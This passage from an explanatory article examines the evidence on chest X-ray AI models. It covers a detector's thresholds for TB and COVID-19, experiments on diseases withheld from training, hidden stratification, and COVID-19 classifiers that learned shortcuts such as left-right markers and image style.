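In other groups' studies, the measured accuracy of chest X-rays for COVID-19 varied widely with the patients and the reader. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* reports that radiologists looking for COVID-19 in 948 emergency patients with breathing difficulty had a sensitivity of 51% and a specificity of 73%, close to the Chicago figures. In *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography in high COVID-19 prevalence setting*, an expert at a European hospital had a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity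 of 81%. Two trainees who read the same 680 patients' X-rays together had a sensitivity of 75% but a specificity of only 58%. *Screening, Diagnostic and Prognostic Tests for COVID-19* cites a meta-analysis of 34 imaging studies in which the sensitivity of chest X-rays ranged from 57% to 89% and the false-positive rate from 11% to 89%. All of these readers were looking for COVID-19, which is a different task from marking X-rays as abnormal.

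A model trained on COVID-19 images can also do better than 0.68. *DeepCOVID-XR* (2021) reports an AUC of 0.88 for such a model on American patients, compared with 0.85 for a panel of experienced chest radiologists. Such detectors have problems, including a tendency to learn shortcuts. But if the 0.88 figure is even roughly right, chest X-rays contain a good deal of information about COVID-19 that a single score for "abnormal" doesn't capture. Nabulsi and colleagues expected training on COVID-19 images to improve the result.

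### What happened at the threshold

The researchers chose the thresholds for COVID-19 on 200 X-rays from the first Chicago hospital, 65 of them from patients with the disease, and then left those 200 out of the test. One threshold aimed for 95% sensitivity and the other for 95% specificity. The researchers had not trained the network on COVID-19, but they used COVID-19 cases to set the thresholds for its yes-or-no decisions, so in that sense the disease was only partly unseen.

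| | Flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | COVID-19 patients cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First hospital (1,819 patients)** | | | | |
| Model, high-sensitivity threshold | 1,710 | 0.97 | 0.08 | about 16 |
| Model, high-specificity threshold | 261 | 0.23 | 0.90 | about 450 |
| Radiologists | 625 | 0.55 | 0.75 | about 260 |
| **Second hospital (605 patients)** | | | | |
| Model, high-sensitivity threshold | 546 | 0.91 | 0.10 | about 26 |
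| Model, high-specificity threshold | 68 | 0.17 | 0.94 | about 240 |
| Radiologists | 253 | 0.53 | 0.68 | about 135 |

The last column is a calculation from the published rates.

At the high-sensitivity threshold, the model flagged 94% of the patients at the first hospital, which is nearly the same result as flagging everyone. Of the 109 patients it did not flag, about 16 had COVID-19.

Nabulsi and Chen explain the false alarms by saying that many of the flagged patients without COVID-19 had other findings that needed attention. Some did, but the published figures show that most did not. Of the 1,236 patients without COVID-19 at the first hospital, 24.9% had another finding, which leaves about 928 with neither COVID-19 nor any finding that the radiologist noted. The model cleared only 93 patients without COVID-19. Even if all 93 were among those 928, it flagged the other 835, or 90% of the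 group. These patients made up at least 73% of its false alarms for COVID-19. By the same calculation, the model flagged at least 85% of such patients at the second hospital, and they made up at least 65% of the false alarms there.

This result is possible despite an AUC of 0.86 for abnormality because of how the researchers set the threshold. They chose it to reach 95% sensitivity on 65 COVID-19 patients, so it could miss at most three of them. If 45% of those patients had normal-looking X-rays, as in the test set, the threshold had to be low enough to flag at least 26 of about 29 such X-rays, or about 90%. If normal-looking X-rays get about the same scores whether or not the patient has the virus, the model should also flag about 90% of the patients who had neither COVID-19 nor a finding, which matches the test-set figures.

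A better network would have had the same problem. If a disease often leaves no trace on X-rays, an abnormality detector can reach 95% sensitivity only by also flagging healthy lungs. On the Indian test set, where the threshold was based on visible abnormalities, the model cleared 38% of the normal X-rays with a sensitivity of 98%. A threshold of that kind would have missed more COVID-19 patients in Chicago, but a flag would have been stronger evidence that something was wrong.

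At the high-specificity threshold, the model instead missed most COVID-19 patients, catching 23% of them at the first hospital and 17% at the second. The threshold had to clear 95% of the patients without COVID-19. About a quarter of those patients had other lung problems, so the threshold had to be higher than most of the scores in that quarter, and few COVID-19 patients scored that high. About half of the patients the model flagged at the first hospital still didn't have the disease. The radiologists' results fell between the model's at the two thresholds. The study also plots the model's results at thresholds in between, but its tables give figures only for these two.

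According to Nabulsi and colleagues, the thresholds carried over well from the first hospital to the second. This is fair for sensitivity, which fell only from 97% to 91%. But at the second hospital, a negative result barely lowered a patient's chance of having COVID-19, from 48% before the X-ray to 44% after it (an NPV of 0.56).

The researchers also describe the model as on par with radiologists at ruling out disease, because its NPVs for COVID-19 (0.85 and 0.56) were comparable to the radiologists' (0.78 and 0.62). But NPV doesn't show how many patients each of them cleared. At the first hospital, the radiologists correctly cleared about 930 patients without COVID-19 and wrongly cleared about 260 who had it. The model correctly cleared 93 and wrongly cleared 16. Which is better depends on how much harm a missed case would do and how many people the hospital can isolate or test again.

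Choosing the thresholds also required 200 patients with reliable PCR results. A hospital in the first weeks of an outbreak has no such patients and would have to use a threshold chosen for some other purpose. The study doesn't include that case, which would have been easy to simulate by applying the Indian threshold to the Chicago images unchanged. The result would have been better evidence of readiness for a new disease than the figures in the table.

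### The patients whose first PCR test was negative

The researchers identified 21 patients who had a negative PCR test for COVID-19 and then a positive one within five days. The model flagged 20 of them (95.2%) using the X-ray taken at the time of the negative test. At first, this looks like evidence that the model can detect infections that PCR misses. If that held up, doctors could use the model to catch those infections.

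Catching 20 out of 21 patients means little without the false-alarm rate. The researchers don't say which threshold they used, but it was presumably the high-sensitivity one, since the other caught fewer than a quarter of COVID-19 patients. At the first hospital, the high-sensitivity threshold flagged 94% of everybody. A program that flagged 94% of patients at random, without looking at the X-rays, would catch at least 20 out of 21 about 64% of the time. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 77% to 99%.

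A useful version of this test would compare the 21 patients with people whose first swab was negative and who stayed negative. If the model flagged far fewer of the second group, its flag would be a reason to repeat the swab. But at a specificity of 8%, the model flags 92% of people without the disease, so it almost certainly would not have flagged far fewer of the second group.

### The researchers' own caveats

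Nabulsi and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. They say that PPV and specificity were harder to interpret because the disease sets had labels only for TB or COVID-19 status, not for normal or abnormal. They note that one of the TB sets lacked clinical tests, though they give the wrong number for the set. They add that the radiologists read the images without the patient's history, which a doctor would normally have. In March 2020, knowing that a patient had a fever, a cough and a sick relative would have changed how a radiologist read a faint opacity, so the radiologists' figures probably understate how well they read X-rays in practice.

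The researchers collected all the data retrospectively, after the patients' care was over, so the model's output had no effect on anyone's treatment. The output didn't affect treatment in the Zambian study either, even though that study enrolled patients as they came in, because the staff there didn't see the scores.

### From two diseases to unseen diseases in general

The test sets contain 294 patients with TB and 873 with COVID-19, enough to estimate the model's performance on each disease fairly precisely. But a claim about unseen diseases in general rests on a sample of two. Suppose, generously, that the two were drawn at random from all the diseases missing from the training data and that the model counts as successful on both. A model that succeeds on only about 22% of unseen diseases would still succeed on both about 5% of the time (0.22² ≈ 0.05). At a 5% threshold, then, the results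 are compatible with a model that fails on more than three-quarters of unseen diseases.

The two diseases weren't a random sample of new diseases either. Public collections of TB images were available, and COVID-19 was filling hospitals while the researchers were working. Both diseases infect the lungs and commonly appear on X-rays as opacities or consolidation. Opacities were among the most frequent findings in the Indian hospitals. In their preprint, Nabulsi and colleagues counted them in 597 of the 1,845 abnormal test images, and the training images came from the same hospitals. The two diseases were therefore about as similar to the training data as new diseases could be. TB may have been even more similar, because the search of the reports could have missed some TB cases in the training data.

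The model's performance on findings in its training data gives a better idea of how well it would detect other diseases. In the Indian test set, its AUC was 0.99 for effusions but only 0.84 for enlargement of the hilum, the area where the large vessels and airways enter the lung. The researchers note that high blood pressure in the lung's arteries can cause this enlargement. The model would probably give high scores to a new disease that filled the chest with fluid, but it would more easily miss one that only enlarged the hilum.

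The researchers seem to have become more careful about this. The preprint's title refers to "Generalization to Unseen Diseases", while the published title names tuberculosis and COVID-19. In their blog post, Nabulsi and Chen write that they had shown generalisation to unseen diseases "but not necessarily unseen CXR findings". The published abstract still makes the broader claim that the results suggest the system "generalizes to new patient populations and unseen diseases". The evidence supports that claim for TB with visible signs. For COVID-19, it supports the narrower claim that the model could still rank abnormal X-rays above normal ones in a hospital with many patients who had a disease it was not trained on.

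## What happens when a model has a fixed list of diseases

Unlike the Google model, most chest X-ray models give a separate score for each item on a list, such as pneumonia or an effusion. This is more useful to a doctor because it names the problem, but a patient may have something that isn't on the list. For example, Nabulsi and colleagues note that a pneumonia detector might not flag interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lung tissue.

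### How an unlisted disease can end up as "no disease"

*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical design. The researchers collected 224,316 X-rays from Stanford Hospital and trained networks to give each image 14 scores. Twelve are for abnormalities, one is for devices such as tubes and pacemakers, and one is for "No Finding". Most of the twelve abnormalities are findings rather than diseases, though pneumonia is a diagnosis.

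The network can give several items a high score at once. In the simplest version, its loss is the cross-entropy added up over the list:

$$L = -\sum_{o} \left[\, y_o \log p_o + (1 - y_o) \log (1 - p_o) \,\right].$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the score for item *o*, and *y<sub>o</sub>* is 1 if the item is present and 0 if it is absent. The sum skips items the radiologist was unsure about. An unlisted disease has no term of its own, so what the network learns about it depends heavily on whether X-rays showing it are labeled "No Finding".

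Irvin and colleagues assigned the labels with a program that reads the impression at the end of each radiology report. They say the program assigns "No Finding" if it finds no listed abnormality described as present or uncertain. A patient whose only problem is an unlisted disease would then be labeled "No Finding", and the network would be trained to call such X-rays normal. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) says instead that the program assigns "No Finding" only if the impression mentions no abnormality at all. Under that rule, the network would learn that the patient's X-ray isn't normal, but not why. The list of labels alone doesn't show which rule applies.

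Even the stricter rule depends on what the radiologist wrote in the impression, the summary of the report. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a report on a patient with Hodgkin's lymphoma. The radiologist described bulky, abnormal outlines in the centre of the chest in the body of the report, but wrote in the impression only that there was no consolidation to suggest pneumonia. The labelling program wrongly marked pneumonia as present. A program that read only the impression, and read it correctly, would have labelled this X-ray "No Finding" despite the lymphoma.

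*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) shows how much the "No Finding" label depends on what annotators examine. In one set of about 650 X-rays, two people who labelled the images gave 14% and 20% this label, while two who labelled the reports gave it to about 3%. In a second set, annotators gave the label to none of the reports when they used the findings section and to 8% when they used the impression.

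A disease may also be missing from the training images, as COVID-19 was for any model trained before 2020. Under Irvin and colleagues' rule, every training X-ray is labeled either "No Finding" or with at least one listed abnormality as present or uncertain. The network therefore never sees a training example where every item should score low, which would be the right answer for an unlisted disease. It can do well in training by raising the "No Finding" score whenever it detects no listed abnormality. If it works this way, it will score an unfamiliar disease as normal.

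Short disease lists leave out a lot. In *VinDr-CXR* (2020), a public collection of 18,000 X-rays, radiologists marked "other diseases" on 27% of the training images and 22% of the test images. Many of those X-rays probably also showed a listed finding, so a model could still flag them as abnormal. A longer list would leave out less, though it still could not include a disease that nobody has described yet. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out 'unremarkable' chest x-rays?* describes a commercial product that can detect up to 124 findings.

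### The CheXseen experiment

In *CheXseen*, Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021) tested what happens to unlisted diseases by hiding part of CheXpert's list. The seen diseases were consolidation, effusion and enlarged heart. The six unseen ones were pneumothorax, fracture, lung lesion, edema (fluid in the lung tissue), atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) and "pleural other" (other problems of the lung's lining). They dropped the remaining labels because those overlapped with others or, for devices, had little clinical importance.

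Most of the nine items that Shi and colleagues call diseases are findings. Their experiment therefore comes closer than Google's to testing whether a model can detect an unfamiliar kind of finding.

They trained four models of the same design and tested them on 500 X-ray studies that radiologists had labelled by majority vote. The AUCs measure how well each model separated X-rays with any disease from X-rays with none:

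| Model | Training images | Training labels | Only unseen diseases | Only seen diseases | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Diseases | All | Nine diseases and "no disease" | 0.957 | 0.962 | 0.999 |
| Any Disease | All | "No disease" only | 0.961 | 0.967 | 0.999 |
| Subset-Unlabeled | All | Three seen diseases and "no disease" | 0.957 | 0.974 | 0.999 |
| Subset-Unseen | None with an unseen disease | Three seen diseases and "no disease" | 0.937 | 0.968 | 0.997 |

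Removing only the labels made no difference on X-rays that showed only unseen diseases. This is expected, because the Subset-Unlabeled model seems to have been trained with the original "no disease" labels, so an X-ray with only a fracture would still not have been labeled "no disease". The Google model would have been in the same position if some TB cases had remained in its training data under the label "abnormal".

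Removing the images as well did lower performance. Shi and colleagues report an AUC difference of 0.028 between the two Subset models (95% confidence interval 0.011 to 0.047), though the AUCs in their table differ by only 0.020. Some of the drop could come from the smaller training set. Edema appears in 26% of the studies by CheXpert's counts, so the Subset-Unseen model was trained without at least a quarter of them. However, the two models did not differ significantly on X-rays with only seen diseases, so the smaller training set probably wasn't the main cause.

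Some of the unseen diseases were also common, or looked like a disease the model had trained on. Shi and colleagues say they split the diseases by how common they were, so as to train only on common ones. But in CheXpert, the unseen diseases edema (26%) and atelectasis (16%) are both more common than enlarged heart (12%) and consolidation (7%), which were used in training. Edema, atelectasis and many lesions also appear as white areas, as consolidation does. A model that had learned to detect consolidation could therefore flag them without having learned anything about fractures or pneumothorax.

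The Subset-Unseen model reached 0.937 on unseen diseases after training on only three kinds of abnormality. The Google model may therefore have detected TB more because TB resembles the diseases in its training data than because its abnormal class was broad.

### How often would the model report "no disease"?

Shi and colleagues conclude that models tend to misclassify unseen diseases as "no disease", and they warn that this could delay treatment. Their AUCs don't establish this tendency, because AUC measures only ranking. Measuring how often the model would report "no disease" requires choosing a threshold and counting the misses, which they don't report doing.

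As a rough estimate, suppose that the scores of normal and diseased X-rays follow bell curves of equal width, and that the threshold correctly clears 90% of normal X-rays. The model would then miss about 13% of the X-rays that show only an unseen disease if its AUC were 0.957, and about 19% if it were 0.937. Removing the images would increase misses by nearly half, which matters to patients, but the model would still flag about four in five of these X-rays.

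In another respect the experiment may be too optimistic, because neither Subset model was trained on X-rays that showed an unlisted disease but were labelled "no disease". Such labels can occur in practice. *A monotonic multi-expert Vision Transformer for clinically reliable chest X-ray classification* notes that "No Finding" images in ChestX-ray14 may contain findings outside its list. A model trained on such labels could do worse than either Subset model, because training would reward it for classifying unlisted diseases as "no disease". Shi and colleagues could have tested this by relabelling every X-ray that had only an unseen disease as "no disease".

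### An unlisted disease beside a listed one

Even the Subset-Unseen model had an AUC of 0.997 for X-rays that showed both a seen and an unseen disease, though it only had to detect the seen one to classify them correctly. If the model reports an effusion in a patient who also has a broken rib, the patient at least gets a doctor's attention, but the output doesn't indicate the broken rib.

The unseen diseases did not stop the models from identifying the seen ones either. The Subset-Unseen model had an AUC of 0.958 for effusions, compared with 0.956 for the All Diseases model, which was trained on all the labels. For enlarged hearts, the Subset-Unlabeled model did better than the All Diseases model (0.909 against 0.863), even though both learned from the same images. Shi and colleagues suggest that training on many labels at once can make the labels interfere with each other. If so, a longer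 list of diseases may reduce accuracy on some of them.

Commercial products performed worse on X-rays with several findings. *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a test of four products on 2,040 X-rays from Danish hospitals. The test covered airspace disease (a pattern that pneumonia or edema can cause), pneumothorax and effusion. The products' specificity was lowest in patients with four or more findings.

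This is consistent with CheXseen's figure of 0.997, which measures how well a model detects that anything is wrong. Extra findings make an X-ray easier to flag as abnormal, but they also give the model more chances to report a listed finding that isn't there. In one patient, all four products labeled fibrosis, or scarring of the lungs, as airspace disease. So a model can give an unlisted finding the wrong name instead of reporting "no disease". That is usually the safer error because someone will look at the X-ray, but it could lead to the wrong treatment.

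### Whether the network contains information it doesn't report

Shi and colleagues also examined the penultimate layer, whose outputs the network uses to calculate its final scores. These outputs could contain signs of a fracture even if the network has no score for fractures.

They ran the 200 studies in CheXpert's validation set through each trained network and recorded the numbers in this layer. They then trained a small separate classifier to predict from those numbers whether an X-ray showed any of the six unseen diseases. On the test set, these classifiers had an average AUC of 0.873, compared with 0.860 for classifiers that used only the final scores. The AUC was 0.870 with the Subset-Unseen network, which was trained without any images of the unseen diseases.

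However, the small classifier needed labelled examples of the unseen diseases, which a hospital facing a new disease would not yet have. The result suggests that the network contains information useful for detecting these diseases, but not that it would detect them without the classifier.

It's also unclear how specific that information is. The Any Disease model has only one output, which indicates whether the X-ray looks normal. A classifier that used this output alone detected the unseen diseases with an AUC of 0.875, slightly better than one that used the whole penultimate layer of the Subset-Unseen network. A score for "normal" can't distinguish a fracture from an effusion. Much of the 0.87 may therefore come from separating sick patients from healthy ones, and some from diseases occurring together. Heart failure, for instance, can cause an enlarged heart, effusions and edema in the same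 patient.

A more informative test would leave out normal images and compare X-rays that show an unseen disease with X-rays that show only seen ones. Shi and colleagues don't report that comparison. Small abnormalities may be especially hard to detect, since *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) reports that the internal features of large pretrained networks lose information about small lesions.

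### Later work with withheld diseases

No later study appears to have directly repeated CheXseen on chest X-rays. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a competition to recognise six findings, including scoliosis and goitre, without training labels for them. But the organisers withheld only the labels, which did not reduce performance in CheXseen. Models in such competitions can also use the names of the findings, which is a different approach from using a fixed list.

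The closest recent experiment uses CT scans of the liver. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosis by Composition*, trained a network to locate 40 findings instead of naming diseases. A fixed rule, taken from clinical guidelines, then combines the findings into a diagnosis. For an abscess, the rule requires two findings: a cystic (fluid-filled) structure and a rim that turns bright after an injection of contrast dye. The rule calculates a weighted average of the finding scores *a<sub>m</sub>*, in which low scores count for much more than high ones:

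$$S = \frac{\sum_m a_m e^{-10 a_m}}{\sum_m e^{-10 a_m}}.$$

If the network gives the cystic structure 0.9 and the rim 0.2, the score for an abscess is about 0.20, so one missing finding is enough to rule out the diagnosis.

Hou and colleagues report that this method was significantly better at detecting and locating diseases withheld from training than methods that learned from disease names or written reports. In one example, a network trained on hemangiomas (benign tumours of blood vessels) located a bile duct cancer, while the competing methods failed.

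This supports the idea that a new disease is easier to detect if it consists of familiar findings. But somebody has to write down which findings define the disease, so the method can't name one that doctors haven't yet characterised. A disease whose main sign is outside the 40 findings would still be hard to detect. The results also may not carry over to chest X-rays, which are flat and show much less detail than CT.

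### How an average can hide a failure

CheXseen's AUC of 0.937 combines six unseen diseases, and Shi and colleagues don't report them separately. CheXpert's test set has only about a dozen images of pneumothorax and fewer than ten of fractures, so the combined AUC mostly reflects the other four diseases.

If every group of sick patients is compared with the same normal X-rays, the overall AUC is the average of the groups' AUCs, weighted by their size. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.96 on 95% of the unseen cases and does no better than chance on the other 5%. Its overall AUC is

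$$0.95 \times 0.96 + 0.05 \times 0.50 = 0.937,$$

exactly the published figure. CheXseen's result is therefore compatible with a model that can't detect fractures at all.

A label such as "lung cancer" or "pneumothorax" covers several visually different groups of patients, and a good average can hide poor performance on a small group that nobody has labelled separately. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

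Their main example is a network trained on ChestX-ray14. It had an AUC of 0.87 for pneumothorax overall. When a radiologist reviewed its errors, many of the missed cases turned out to have no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the trapped air out. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. (The three figures don't quite fit together. Since 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain, the weighted average should be about 0.91, so the researchers may have used different comparison images.)

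The network did worst on patients without a drain. These patients most needed a diagnosis, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, while patients with a drain are already being treated.

A model with a single "abnormal" label can have the same problem. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained one on MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled only normal or abnormal. Its AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for X-rays with metal implants and 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease. The labels marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal, which partly explains the lower score. The researchers consider this failure unlikely to harm patients, because degenerative disease is rarely urgent. But it shows that replacing a list of diseases with one broad label doesn't guarantee equal performance on everything the label covers.

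Researchers can look for weak subgroups by labelling the test set in more detail, by reviewing errors one at a time, or by having software group similar images. The last approach takes the least work, but its results are uneven. On the pneumothorax images, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' software produced one group with many errors and one with few. A drain was visible in 17% of the images in the first group and 84% in the second. On the MURA images, the software barely separated the degenerative cases from the rest.

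More recent work has found groups of X-rays, unrelated to any particular disease, on which models perform poorly. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, grouped X-rays by their balance of coarse and fine detail, which can vary with the scanner and the processing. Performance varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size, in some cases nearly twice as much. AUCs were often much lower on the most unusual images, though in some collections they were higher. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that important failures don't always follow the categories in the available patient and scanner data, so a hospital may have no record of the characteristic that matters.

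All of these methods need test-set examples of the subgroup on which the model performs poorly. They can reveal that a model misses pneumothoraces in patients without chest drains, but not how it will handle a disease absent from the test set.

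## How COVID-19 detectors learned shortcuts instead of disease

In 2020, many researchers who trained networks on labelled COVID-19 X-rays reported high accuracy. Some of those networks had mostly learned to recognise where an X-ray came from. An X-ray's source is an example of a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease.

### How a shortcut forms

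Few X-rays of COVID-19 were public early in the pandemic, so researchers gathered positive images wherever they could and took negative ones from older collections. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, most of the published papers used negative images from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five in Guangzhou, China. A network trained on those images and on X-rays of adults with COVID-19 could classify nearly every image correctly by telling children from adults.

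An invented example shows why training favours the shortcut. Suppose hospital A supplies 500 X-rays of COVID-19 patients and hospital B supplies 500 of other patients. Opacities appear in 60% of the COVID-19 patients and 20% of the others. Hospital A marks the patient's right side with a round "R" and hospital B uses a square one, but 2% of the X-rays at each hospital carry the other's marker. The developers hope to use the network at hospital C, which has patients with and without COVID-19 and puts a round marker on every X-ray.

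| The network uses | Lowest possible training loss | AUC at A and B | AUC at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacities only | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Markers only | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

Training lowers the loss, so it pushes the network towards the markers. Once the network has learned the markers, learning lung opacities as well cuts the loss by only 0.007, whereas learning opacities from scratch would cut it by about 0.086.

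Testing the network on new images from hospitals A and B would not expose the problem, because those images have the same markers. At hospital C, the network gives every patient the same high score and flags them all.

### The University of Washington audit

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee looked for this problem in real X-rays in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2021. The University of Washington's Allen School of computer science describes the usual training data as "worst-case confounding", in which every positive image comes from one dataset and every negative image from another. Techniques that weaken milder associations fail here because the disease label always matches the dataset the image came from.

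Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that DeGrave and colleagues audited hundreds of models. Developers tended to publish instructions for building a model rather than the trained model, so the team built a network typical of the published ones and then varied it.

DeGrave and colleagues trained their network on 408 COVID-19 images, collected from journal figures and websites, and on negative images from the American ChestX-ray14 collection. They tested it on held-out images from the same sources and on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The network did very well on the held-out images, but they report that it lost half of its predictive performance on the Spanish ones. If "performance" means how far the AUC is above the 0.5 expected by chance, the AUC would have fallen from nearly 1.0 to about 0.75.

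The researchers then trained on the Spanish images. They had expected fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative images came from the same region and research team, but performance still dropped sharply on the other collection. The Spanish negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, at different dates, which evidently left differences the network could use.

A drop on new data could have other causes. Simpler networks, which might be less prone to learning shortcuts, did no better. Many COVID-19 patients have normal X-rays, which lowered the Google model's scores on the disease. The Spanish test could also have been harder, because journal figures probably show more obvious cases. DeGrave and colleagues checked this by counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the drop remained.

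To find out which features the network used, the researchers first made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects the score. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows from the journal figures, the edges of the image, and the diaphragm. The researchers then trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), a system that learns to alter images from one group until they look like the other. The GAN made the lungs whiter or darker, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed markers and changed the image borders. The original classifier usually assigned the altered images to the group they were made to resemble.

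The most direct evidence comes from editing images by hand. The researchers swapped the left-right markers between two X-rays, one from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it. This multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. For comparison, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging by the reported *p*-values, four of those patches had a larger effect than the markers on the negative image, and none did on the positive one. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

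### Why a good result at another hospital isn't enough

Some shortcuts also work at other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray was front-to-back (AP) or back-to-front (PA), about as reliably on images from outside sources as on images from their training source. Suppose that at each of two hospitals, 80% of COVID-19 patients have AP X-rays because they are too ill to stand, compared with 30% of other patients. A network that recognised only the view would have an AUC of (0.80 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.75 at both, so its developers would see no drop in performance at the second hospital.

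For this reason, the researchers conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of their models' performance. Half of that performance disappeared on outside images, and shortcuts that also work on those images could explain some of the rest. The researchers don't measure how much, so "a minority" is an inference.

A transferable shortcut may even help prediction. DeGrave gives the example of a system that judges a patient to be elderly and infers a higher risk of COVID-19. The inference may be right on average, but a doctor who already knows the patient's age would count it twice.

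DeGrave thought it safe to assume that models like the audited ones were rarely or never used clinically. According to the Allen School, several hospitals did deploy one of the audited models, COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it for care or only for research.

### Contrast and sharpness

Cropping out the markers doesn't remove the effects of the scanner and its software, which alter the whole image, including the lungs. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) examined whether contrast and sharpness could reveal the label.

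Researchers took 46,894 normal X-rays from a Boston hospital, changed the contrast or sharpness of a random half, and trained networks to tell the altered images from the others. None of the patients had a recorded finding, so the networks could learn only the change in contrast or sharpness, not a disease. The researchers then used these networks to check COVID-19 image collections. If such a network can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the two groups must differ in image style.

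Before relying on the networks, the researchers tested them on X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where the positive and negative images came from the same hospitals over the same months. The AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56, close to chance. When the researchers altered one group of images, the networks separated the two groups perfectly.

On COVIDx, the public collection built for COVID-Net, the sharpness network had an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast network 0.81, though neither had been trained on any COVID-19 images. On three collections that medical institutions assembled, the networks' AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

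Zhang and colleagues also trained ordinary COVID-19 detectors on COVIDx and on the Henry Ford images, which are similar in number:

| Training images | In-house AUC | Wisconsin | Spain | US multi-centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Anyone comparing only in-house results would have chosen the COVIDx detector, which was much worse everywhere else. The Henry Ford figures are also more believable than the near-perfect scores of 2020 as an estimate of how well a network can identify COVID-19 from an X-ray.

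The study doesn't show how much of the COVIDx detector's failure was due to contrast and sharpness. COVIDx may contain other shortcuts, such as markers and differences in age. To separate these effects, the researchers would have to equalise contrast and sharpness across the collection, retrain the detector, and see how much of the drop remained. They leave correcting the problem to future work.

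### Attempts to reduce the problem

Better data is probably the most reliable remedy. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that each hospital in a study should supply both positive and negative images, as Henry Ford did. Collecting more images of the wrong kind doesn't necessarily help, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, which offers software to check large collections for problems before training. But a balanced collection may not exist in the first weeks of an outbreak.

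Mai and Hall (2025), in *Noise Injection*, tried to work with a small, imperfect dataset. They trained a network to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia on 509 Spanish X-rays, adding four kinds of random noise, such as scattered black and white dots. The noise should make fine details of a scanner's style less reliable as clues. They tested the network on 97 images from the same Spanish collections and 849 from the United States and Germany, and averaged the results over 31 training runs.

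Without noise, the AUC was 0.886 in-house and 0.827 outside. With noise, it was 0.858 in-house and 0.879 outside, so the gap shrank from 0.060 to 0.021 and the outside AUC became the higher one. About a third of that swing came from the drop in in-house performance. Pneumonia is the positive class here, so specificity is the share of COVID-19 patients the network identified. That share fell in-house and barely changed outside, which widened the specificity gap from 0.046 to 0.112.

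Noise helped much less when the images of the two diseases came from unrelated sources. With German COVID-19 images and Spanish pneumonia images, the AUC without noise was 0.999 in-house and 0.721 outside. Noise raised the outside AUC to 0.768, but at the chosen threshold the network identified only 19% of outside COVID-19 patients, down from 27%. In the main experiment's outside test, the COVID-19 images came from Arkansas and Germany and the pneumonia images from two other American institutions, so differences between sources could have raised or lowered that AUC as well.

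If developers know what the shortcut is, they can correct for it directly. Kina and Petersen did this for chest drains in a network that detects pneumothorax, in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026). They built a training set in which three-quarters of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and three-quarters of the other cases didn't. The resulting network had an AUC of 0.995 on test images where drain and disease always went together. On images where only patients without a pneumothorax had a drain, its AUC was 0.23, far worse than guessing.

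Their correction removes the amount that a drain adds to a patient's score. In a training set like this one, the odds of a pneumothorax are 3 to 1 with a drain and 1 to 3 without. Suppose the network gives 0.70 to a patient with a drain and 0.30 to one without. Converting each score to odds and dividing by the odds for that patient's group changes the scores to 0.44 and 0.56, so the patient without a drain ranks higher. A version of this adjustment, fitted to validation images, gave an AUC of 0.73 on both kinds of test image.

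The network must therefore have contained real information about pneumothorax, even though its scores depended mostly on the drain. But the correction works only for a shortcut that someone has noticed, because the drain has to be labeled in the validation images and recorded as present or absent for each new patient.

Spectral analysis, which Halimi and colleagues used to group images by coarse and fine detail, can help find images on which a model is unreliable without anyone having to identify the cause first. They trained networks on Stanford images, then used a Fourier transform to build a profile of how strong the patterns in each test image were at each level of detail. For effusions in ChestX-ray14, the AUC was 0.835 overall but 0.645 for images with unusual profiles. Splitting the same images by age, sex or view would not have revealed this weak group, because the AUCs for those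 splits were all between 0.82 and 0.86. The method doesn't change the network, and a low AUC on unusual images doesn't prove that a shortcut caused it.

### Could the Google model have learned shortcuts?

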